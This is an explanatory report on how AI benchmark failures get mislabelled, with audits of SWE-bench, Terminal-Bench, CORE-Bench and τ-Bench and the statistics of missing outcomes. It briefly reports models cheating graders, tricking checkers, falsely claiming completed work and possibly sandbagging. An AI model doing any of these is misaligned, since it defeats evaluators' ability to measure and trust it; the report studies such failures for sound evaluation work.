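# Ambiguous failure labels in AI evaluation datasets

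## What a failure label records

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks, and a person or program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The score is the share of passes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that people rely on such scores when they decide about release, funding and deployment. The dataset usually does not record why each attempt failed. The model may have been unable to do the task, it may have done the task but been failed by a faulty test, or it may never have had a fair chance because the machine it ran on crashed. All of these are recorded as the same fail, so anyone who reuses the results has to decide what it means.

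In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks drawn from open-source Python projects, the model receives a written issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to produce a patch. The patch must pass a set of hidden tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that nothing else has broken. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid patches fail with an import error, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). These patches get the same fail label that a model would get for misunderstanding the issue entirely.

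### Labels, outcomes and the parts of a run

The recorded label is the pass or fail result. The true outcome is whether the run showed the property under test, which in the pylint task means whether the patch fixes the problem. A recorded failure is a genuine failure if the model fell short, and a spurious failure if something other than the tested ability caused it. It is an ambiguous failure until someone establishes its cause.

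Ambiguity in this sense describes what people know about a run whose failure was either genuine or spurious all along. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole tasks, that an indeterminate task is one with too little evidence to classify it as hard or broken, rather than one halfway between the two.

The recorded label comes from a grader, which may be a set of tests, a rule that compares the answer with a stored one, another language model, or a person. Tests and matching rules are cheap to run and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, as in the pylint problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this brittleness as their main weakness.

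Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model, turns the model into an agent. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a poorly designed scaffold can cause a run to fail even when the model could have completed the task.

The transcript is the stored record of what the model received, did and produced. It is usually the best evidence of why a run failed, since a reader can see whether the model made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. However, it isn't sufficient on its own. In Anthropic's example, an agent can say at the end of a transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

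### One value for many causes

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues reviewed the production record of its third version and found 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, all of which are displayed as 0%.

Two of the 125 tasks show how little can be concluded from that figure. Agents failed all 33 attempts at iron-codex, but its author's reference solution passed and crashes did not account for most of the failures, so the zero is some evidence about what agents can do. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any substantive work began, so the zero reflects the infrastructure rather than the agents' ability.

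Across the whole set, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues kept 78 tasks as candidates for real difficulty. Of the others, 14 had a reference solution that failed, 8 were dominated by infrastructure problems, 4 could be passed only by tricking the checker, and 21 had too little evidence either way. For the 78, the evidence shows only that one known solution works and that the agents didn't find one. It doesn't show whether each agent failed at the hard part or got stuck installing software. In 53 of the 78 cases, the reference solution had run only once.

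METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, drew up an early list of the causes of failure in single runs. Its "spurious" causes include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, incorrect automatic scoring, missing files and wrongly set time limits. They also include ethical refusals and a model's habit of submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Its "real" causes include faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept and trouble using information from earlier in the context.

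METR needed a third group, "tradeoffs", for failures that are easy to fix on one task but whose fix might hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens (the units of text used to measure model usage) belongs in this group. The line between genuine and spurious failures is therefore not always sharp, and METR called the scheme informed guesswork that it had not tested experimentally.

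### The target decides what counts as genuine

METR did not count refusals as genuine failures because it wanted to measure the capabilities that somebody, such as a thief with a copy of the model, could plausibly draw out with moderate extra effort. A little fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal, so refusing does not show that the model lacks the ability. A company that wants to know how often its product, as shipped, completes a customer's request would count the same refusal as a genuine failure.

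A run has no settled true outcome until the evaluator has decided exactly what the reported score should estimate. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that stops an agent early. If the benchmark is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, the limit distorts the measurement. But if it is meant to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, the limit is part of what is being tested, and the open question is whether the result applies to other settings.

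In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in Anthropic's judgement, reached a better solution for the user than the one the task expected. The grader marked it as failed. The failure is spurious if the task is meant to test helpfulness, but someone testing whether agents respect the intent of a policy could reasonably call it genuine.

### Positives, negatives and the costly error

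Statisticians call a case positive if it has the property under test and negative if it doesn't. In a capability test, the property is success, so a recorded failure is a recorded negative. A false negative is a success that the grader marked as a failure.

A safety test usually checks for harmful behaviour, so a positive result is a bad one. It means the agent did something harmful, such as deleting a customer's database, and a false negative is a harm that went unrecorded. A run that crashed before the agent had a chance to misbehave often counts as a negative too, which makes it look like good conduct.

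Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on what the labels are for. When the aim is to catch rare harms, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to prioritise keeping false negatives low, because a person can check a few false positives by hand. When the aim is to support a causal claim, such as that some behaviour makes failure more likely, they want evaluators to control both kinds of error.

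Mislabeled failures can bias a capability score in either direction. If the score helps to decide whether a model is dangerous, successes hidden by failure labels understate the danger. METR's guidelines try to guard against this by treating a significant drop in the score after evaluators exclude or rerun runs as a sign of gaming. METR also warns, in its *autonomy evals guide*, that wrongly treating failures as spurious may overstate what a model can do. A firm choosing a model to do its accounts would probably worry more about overstated ability.

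### An invented set of 1,000 runs

Suppose a capability evaluation has 1,000 runs, 600 recorded as passes and 400 as failures. Reviewers have established that 250 of the failures are genuine, but the other 150 are ambiguous. Of those 150, 100 are actually successes and 50 are genuine failures, but nobody can tell this from the dataset.

| Invented example | Recorded pass | Recorded failure | Total |
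|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| True failure | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The recorded success rate is 60%, but the true rate is 70%. The zero in the table is a simplification, because real graders also pass bad work. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a related coding benchmark, one category of defect was tests that checked too little to catch incomplete fixes.

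This table gives two error rates that people often confuse. The grader marked 100 of the 700 true successes as failures, so its false negative rate is about 14%. Of the 400 recorded failures, 100 are really successes. This 25% is the false omission rate, which describes how far to trust a failure recorded in the dataset. An auditor who rereads a random sample of recorded failures estimates the 25%. Reporting that figure as "the grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions" would greatly overstate the grader's error.

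The two rates can also drift far apart. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate and $m$ the share of true successes that the grader marks as failures. If no true failure gets a pass, then

$$P(\text{true success} \mid \text{recorded failure}) = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

With $m = 1/7$ and $\pi = 0.7$, this gives the 25%. If a much weaker hypothetical model truly succeeds in 70 of 1,000 runs, the same grader misses 10 of those successes, which make up about 1% of the 940 recorded failures. If a very strong hypothetical model truly succeeds in 945 of 1,000 runs, the grader misses 135 successes and only 55 runs genuinely fail, so 71% of the recorded failures are spurious. Assuming the grader misses the same share of every model's successes, the spurious share changes only because the models' success rates differ.

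As models improve, a fail becomes weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. Anthropic's engineers similarly conclude from experience that a task frontier models never pass in many trials is most often broken.

Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, name two quantities used later in this report. The class prior is the share of true positives in a stated population, 70% in the invented example. The label frequency is the probability that a true positive is recorded as positive, 600/700 or about 86%. When every recorded pass is correct, the recorded success rate is the product of the two, here 60%. Only the recorded rate is known, and other pairs of values would produce the same 60%, such as a class prior of 75% with a label frequency of 80%, or a class prior of 60% with a perfect grader.

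### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

An ambiguous failure has a recorded label but no known true outcome, which makes it a missing-data problem. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) takes the same view of research that relies on AI-made labels, and traces the framework to the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work. The central issue is why some outcomes are missing and others aren't.

Sometimes reviewers can't settle a failure for reasons unrelated to the run. For example, a disk fault might wipe a random tenth of the transcripts. The failures reviewers can still settle are a fair sample of all the failures, so the loss reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random."

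"Missing at random" is a weaker condition than "missing completely at random." Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that it allows systematic differences between missing and observed values, as long as other observed variables fully account for them. For example, suppose the storage system cuts off long transcripts and long runs succeed less often, but the length of every run is recorded. If runs of equal length have the same chance of success whether or not their transcripts survived, an analyst can correct for the missing transcripts by comparing runs of equal length.

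The awkward case is data missing not at random, where the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values, possibly including the missing value itself. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a medical guideline, includes both possibilities in its definition. Code reviewers could easily produce this pattern. They recognise a blunder in a minute but hesitate over an unusual patch that might be right. Correct patches then accumulate among the ambiguous failures because they are correct.

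The invented example is of this kind, at least for an analyst who has only the pass and fail column. The recorded failures include 100 runs that actually succeeded, all of them ambiguous, and 300 genuine failures, of which 50 are ambiguous. The 250 settled failures include no successes, so anyone who used them to judge the 150 ambiguous ones would conclude that the grader had made no mistakes. Matching the runs by length or task wouldn't help, because the settled failures include no successes to match with.

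Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, study the related problem of scoring a classifier when some true labels are missing. They note that leaving out the unlabelled cases generally biases the result unless the labels are missing completely at random, and that it is difficult to tell which of the three missing-data mechanisms applies without access to the process that generated the data. An evaluator who assumes that labels are missing completely at random therefore needs to justify the assumption from how the runs, storage and review worked.

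If a dataset confirms only positives, its labels as a whole cannot be missing completely at random, which would be harmless. Every true negative lacks a confirmed label, so whether a label is missing depends on the class. Bekker and Davis point out that labels can be missing completely at random only within the positives.

The most direct remedy is to have careful reviewers establish the true outcomes of a subset of runs. If the evaluator chooses at random which of the 150 ambiguous failures to send to the reviewers, the true outcomes of the rest are missing completely at random within that group. The core idea in *The Measurement Revolution?* is similar: use high-quality labels to estimate how far off the lower-quality ones are, and adjust the result by that amount.

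An evaluator facing those 150 runs has three problems. The first is to find out what made each run fail, as far as transcripts and reruns can show. The second is to decide whether and how to count a run in the success rate when its cause stays unknown or turns out to be a crashed server. The third is to correct for wrong labels in data that other people have already used, by adjusting either the success rate or the classifiers trained on those labels. One option for classifiers is positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on confirmed positives and a pool that mixes positives with negatives.

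## How often recorded failures are not the model's own

The best evidence on spurious failures comes from audits of individual benchmarks, and most of these audits count faulty tasks rather than faulty labels. The two counts can differ widely because some models pass a faulty task anyway, and a sound task produces spurious failures whenever the server running it crashes. If an audit finds that a third of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, that doesn't mean a third of the failures are spurious or that scores are a third too low.

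### Task wording and reference answers

A model can fail a task spuriously when the description leaves out something the grader checks. One task in the original SWE-bench, the 2023 predecessor of SWE-benchVerified, concerns the `copy` setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Users can choose a value for the setting, but it has no effect. A patch passes only if it makes the library issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

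OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By that standard, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that left out too much, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total. These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unfair, because one developer's concern was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI conceded that the filter was likely overzealous.

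A wrong reference answer does more damage, because it marks every correct solution as a failure. The risk is high on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark where a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

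The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies an original set of 350. Errors affected a slightly smaller share of the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) than of the other tiers (128 of 300, or 43%).

Epoch's changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly worded questions, so nobody can tell from the 42% of problems with errors how many recorded failures were spurious. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a third-party summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Outsiders can't repeat most of the review, because Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

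### Graders that reject correct answers

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, and then to answer questions about those results. To allow for small variations, its maintainers at Princeton ran every task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual interval is

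$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 4.97\, s.$$

If a paper's code gives the same number every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only by rounding fails. In Anthropic's example of rigid grading on this benchmark, the grader marked down "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

The maintainers described the repair in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. Eight tasks had overly strict graders or ambiguous questions, and a ninth depended on a dataset that was no longer online. The maintainers regraded the eight by hand and dropped the ninth, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Only two failures remained, so most of this agent's original failures were spurious.

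Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%. Stronger agents often solved a task by a correct method that the designers hadn't expected, and the grader failed them for it. A grader's miss rate can therefore rise as models improve. The spurious share of failures then grows both because models solve more tasks and because the grader rejects a larger fraction of their correct solutions.

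Nicholas Carlini, who found the errors, works at Anthropic, whose model scored higher after the correction. The maintainers, who had no obvious reason to favour the model, spent three days validating his results. But they regraded only one agent's answers, so its 95% score is comparable only with scores regraded in the same way.

METR found a different grading fault in the tasks used to measure its time horizon, the task length (in human expert time) at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models failed if they followed the instruction and did better if they ignored it. This kind of error distorts comparisons between models, whereas a random crash mostly adds noise.

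METR also looked for spurious failures when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's tasks come largely from HCAST, a suite of software tasks with measured human completion times. After reading many failed runs by an earlier version of the model, METR identified seven problem tasks, some ambiguous and some needing tools that the agent didn't have. Removing these seven of the 170 tasks raised the time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept its conclusions because the 95% confidence interval already ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, and GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion.

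METR called its procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failed runs. Errors among the passes would push the estimate the other way. METR had already changed the score to failure for runs in which the model clearly cheated, and counting those runs as successes would have given an estimate of 3 hours 50 minutes. For this model, the decision about how to score these runs affected the estimate more than the seven faulty tasks did.

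Broken tasks matter more as the required reliability goes up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions them among the reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, since even a few failures the model didn't cause can put it below 99%.

### Changing environments and tight limits

Some tasks fail because the computer they run on is set up incorrectly. Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its runs of SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some need network access, for example, and others need software versions that conflict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that leaving them out has almost no effect on scores. On a public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without these tasks and 59.9% with them. Agents elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, which suggests that the fault often lay in the setup rather than the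 task.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more serious problems. Version 2.1 (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In the remaining 11, the instructions didn't match the tests. For instance, the instructions for a task called query-optimize specified PostgreSQL, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent.

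Although 31% of the tasks were defective, scores moved much less. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists results on both versions for 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Twelve scores rose, two fell by less than a point, and the average gain works out to 4.8 percentage points. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents in *Benchmarks as Software* and found gains of up to 12 points. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

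An individual comparison can reverse even when the overall ranking is stable. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% with the scaffold Terminus 2 and 58% with Claude Code. On version 2.1, it scored 63.8% with Terminus 2 and 70.1% with Claude Code. Anyone choosing a scaffold for that model from the old results would probably have chosen the wrong one, although such scores have margins of error of two or three points, so chance may explain part of the change.

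Buchanan and colleagues also found that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks went to work that the repaired version confirms was solvable. This share measures spurious failure more closely than a count of tasks does, though it gives more weight to runs that used more tokens. It also suggests that many failures on defective tasks would have happened without the defects.

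Buchanan led the repair, so the paper isn't an independent check on it. The AI company Z.AI had produced a verified version of the benchmark, and its work contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes, so those 11 have outside support.

Repairing a task suite can also change what it measures. When METR (2026) updated its suite, it thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepted a slight change in the quantity being estimated. A higher score after a repair can therefore come from fairer grading, easier tasks, or both.

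### Scaffolds and refusals

Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than repairing the tasks. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the maintainers' standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, before any grading changes. Regrading and removing tasks then raised the score to 95%. By the maintainers' figures, the scaffold accounted for 36 of the 53 points gained, though Anthropic's account of the rise begins with the grading errors. OpenAI found an even wider relative spread in 2024, when GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold.

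No scaffold suits every model. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard CORE-Bench scaffold than with Claude Code. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, far below its estimate in METR's scaffold, though the two sets of tasks weren't identical. A low score in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do in another.

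A scaffold can cause failures by being too slow for the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and switched from Codex to Terminus 2, which lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time budget for each task closed the gap, and they concluded that Terminus 2, the slower scaffold, was running out of time. As with any limit, whether those failures are spurious depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure.

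Few of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures in METR's evaluation were likely due to the token limit. METR allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt, its highest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

The share of failures caused by refusals is harder to estimate, and none of the audits described here reports a figure. Evaluators could estimate it by running the same tasks on a model with and without its safeguards and comparing the failures. METR (2026) had the kind of access this requires when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the failure would get the same label as one caused by a lack of ability.

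### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem that an engineer flagged.

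OpenAI reported in February 2026 that 59.4% of these 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

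The pylint task is an example of a narrow test. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show that a variable `a` is a string. The original developers put part of their solution in a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. The test file imports that function, so if a patch doesn't define it, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file. The patch fails without any check on the diagram.

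The sympy task has tests that are too wide. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p.$$

When $p$ divides $a$, one solution is $x = 0$, and the function failed to return it. The task description asks only for a fix to this bug. But the tests come from a change that resolved three separate issues, and they also check the other two. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

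The 59.4% is the share of broken tasks among the 138 that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, though it is easy to misquote as the share for all of SWE-bench Verified. Flawed tests are one reason a model keeps failing, so they are probably overrepresented in this group. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Similarly, in the invented example of 1,000 runs, the 100 spurious failures make up 25% of the recorded failures but only 10% of all runs.

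The 16.4% covers only the flaws OpenAI found in the tasks it examined. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may still be too lenient or reject other correct approaches. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark and now labels it "Flawed". That label supports OpenAI's general finding but does not confirm the 16.4% figure.

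All 500 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each task and any one of them could reject it, yet about 82 were flawed. Reviewers seem to find it hard to foresee every valid solution from the description and tests alone. The second group had a better idea of where to look because capable models had been attempting the tasks for two years.

### Why the passes are suspect too

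GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from the release notes in training, and it used that knowledge to pass.

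To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the correct patch and had 15 turns to draw out details, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the solution. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced a patch or task-specific wording for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

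The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how many of their passes depended on this. A model that has memorized a patch may still be able to write it unaided. The evidence is strongest on flawed tasks, because a model that hasn't been trained on the original patch is unlikely to guess an arbitrary function name. On such a task, a capable model may fail while one that memorized the patch passes, and the recorded label then reflects the training data more than programming skill.

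The best score of 80.9% leaves about 95 failed tasks. If a model with that score had failed all 82 flawed tasks, most of its failures would be spurious. Since models pass some flawed tasks from memory, the actual share could be much lower. An evaluator who removed the spurious failures but kept all the passes would replace a bias against the model with one in its favor.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

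In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic coding tasks. By July it had audited that benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken.

OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied how earlier attempts had failed. After several such passes, a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

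Unlike the 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole public set, though it may be too low if some of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are also broken. The two reviews aren't independent, since OpenAI ran both and both started from the same 286 tasks.

The flaws fell into four main types. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions, as in the pylint task. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce. OpenAI used to call this category wide tests, and because the fault is a mismatch between prompt and test, a maintainer could fix either one. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

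Low-coverage tests produce false passes rather than false failures. The engineers chose low coverage as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Subtracting these tasks leaves 23–25% of the benchmark with a flaw that could plausibly cause correct work to fail. For spurious failures, this range is a better figure than 30%.

Models do not always fail broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed 19.7%. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 8–14% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorised patches. OpenAI's probes also found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less often than in SWE-bench Verified.

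OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit. It had an interest in the outcome of both audits, because flawed tests make its own models look weaker, but it also published evidence that one of its models had passed tasks from memory. A failure on a broken task may still be the model's own, since a model can write a bad patch for a task with bad tests. The only way to tell is to look at the patch.

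## Finding the cause of a failure from its transcript

To find out why a run failed, evaluators usually start with its transcript. Kirgis and colleagues set out principles for reading transcripts systematically and tried them on a customer-service benchmark, which gives other evaluators a procedure to follow.

### The procedure

The evaluator first decides what the score should measure, because that determines whether a failure caused by a refusal or a token limit counts as genuine.

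The next step is to check that the transcript is complete. It should contain the instructions and settings the agent received, everything the agent did, its tools' output, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input and decision. Instructions are easy to miss because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add some.

A judge, meaning a language model that labels transcripts, has little evidence about the cause of a failure without the full transcript. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three judges only the final response and the expected answer. The judges disagreed about the more specific causes of failure even though they had the same inputs and definitions.

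Reading every transcript closely takes too long, so the evaluator screens for suspicious tasks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Weak agents should fail a task that is simply hard at least as often as strong agents do, so a task that strong agents fail more often may well be faulty. This kind of screen will miss a fault that affects only occasional runs, such as a server crash.

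The evaluator uses the suspicious transcripts to write a decision rule. They start with a broad question, such as why the agent failed, read some examples, note what could mislead a reader, and narrow the question until it becomes a set of conditions for assigning a label. People or a judge can then apply the rule to the other runs.

The rule should let the reader leave a cause undecided. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge could decline to categorise a failure if it had too little evidence, and a human reviewer then looked at the uncertain cases. Of 1,505 failures, 1,263 were eventually labelled and the other 16% remained ambiguous.

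*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 50 failed runs on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena Verified. The auditors traced nine failures to parser or interface problems. They couldn't firmly establish the cause of the other 41, because four transcripts contained too little information and the labels for the remaining 37 runs were too coarse.

Finally, people label transcripts that weren't used to write the rule and compare their labels with the judge's. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people agree with, and recall is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Kirgis and colleagues also advise counting how often each label occurs in passing transcripts. If agents repeat themselves as often when they succeed as when they fail, repetition is a poor explanation for the failures.

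### The τ-Bench Airline study

τ-Bench, developed by the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. In its airline part, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents, each a different model in the same simple scaffold. Their measure was pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts.

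They screened for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often. They used these to write a rule for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted as judges. In outline, the rule has five steps:

1. Set aside any run that the grader didn't mark as failed.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, blame the agent. Where the policy is ambiguous, treat a minor deviation as compliance.
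3. If the agent ignored a core part of the customer's request and ambiguity can't explain it, blame the agent.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark. The expected actions may contradict the policy or the data that the tools returned, or the answer key may accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent has cleared steps 2 and 3 and such a fault is the best explanation.

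The judge follows the steps in order and stops as soon as it finds an error by the agent, so a run with both a bad action and a broken answer key counts as the agent's failure. This order makes it harder to excuse an agent's failure. The paper is unclear about whether the judges could see the recorded result. Its main text describes them as working without it, but the first step of the rule requires it, so the fail label may have influenced them.

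After the judges' first pass, the researchers checked all 50 tasks by hand and found errors in 25. In nine tasks, the expected actions conflicted with the policy, often because they included a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as an undefined reference to a "wasted" certificate. The other eight had database or grading errors. In one, the date of birth in the answer key didn't match the one the agent's tool returned.

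When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Half of the tasks remained, so if every task has equal weight, the average $x$ on the removed half follows from

$$\frac{40.0 + x}{2} = 20.8, \qquad x = 1.6.$$

The agents had already scored 40.0% on the remaining tasks. The overall score doubled almost entirely because the 25 removed tasks had an average score of 1.6%, and removing 25 sound but very hard tasks with that average would have had the same effect. The evidence that agents were underrated is therefore the faults found in the tasks, not the size of the increase.

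Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' capability as under-elicited by about half. That would be right if the agents did about as well on repaired versions of the 25 excluded tasks as on the others, but excluding the tasks doesn't show whether they would. CORE-Bench provides more direct evidence, because its maintainers regraded the answers Claude Opus 4.5 had given.

Agents may also have passed individual attempts at these tasks far more often than 1.6% of the time. Pass^5 requires an agent to pass all five attempts, so an agent with an independent 44% chance of passing each one would score only 1.6%.

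### How far to trust a model judge

Checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 had flagged as faulty and found two more that it had missed, which gives it a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 70% of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%.

Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem, since the researchers cleared at least six of the tasks that both models flagged. The recall figures may also be too high, because the researchers checked the tasks after they had the models' list.

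A team at Amazon AGI had separately reviewed the same tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of its work only after finishing their own. The two human reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The published counts give 0.64 for the two human reviews. Compared with Kirgis and colleagues' own review, Sonnet 4.5 reaches 0.60 and GPT-5 only 0.44. Sonnet 4.5 was thus about as close to one human team as the other human team was, and the human labels are themselves a somewhat shaky standard.

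Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a model judge can mislabel a grader's mistake, just as a grader can mislabel a run, so someone then has to evaluate the judge. Reading very long transcripts several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks.

They reply that log analysis can be useful even when it is imperfect. Looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than doing additional runs, and costs less because the judge processes the full text only a few times.

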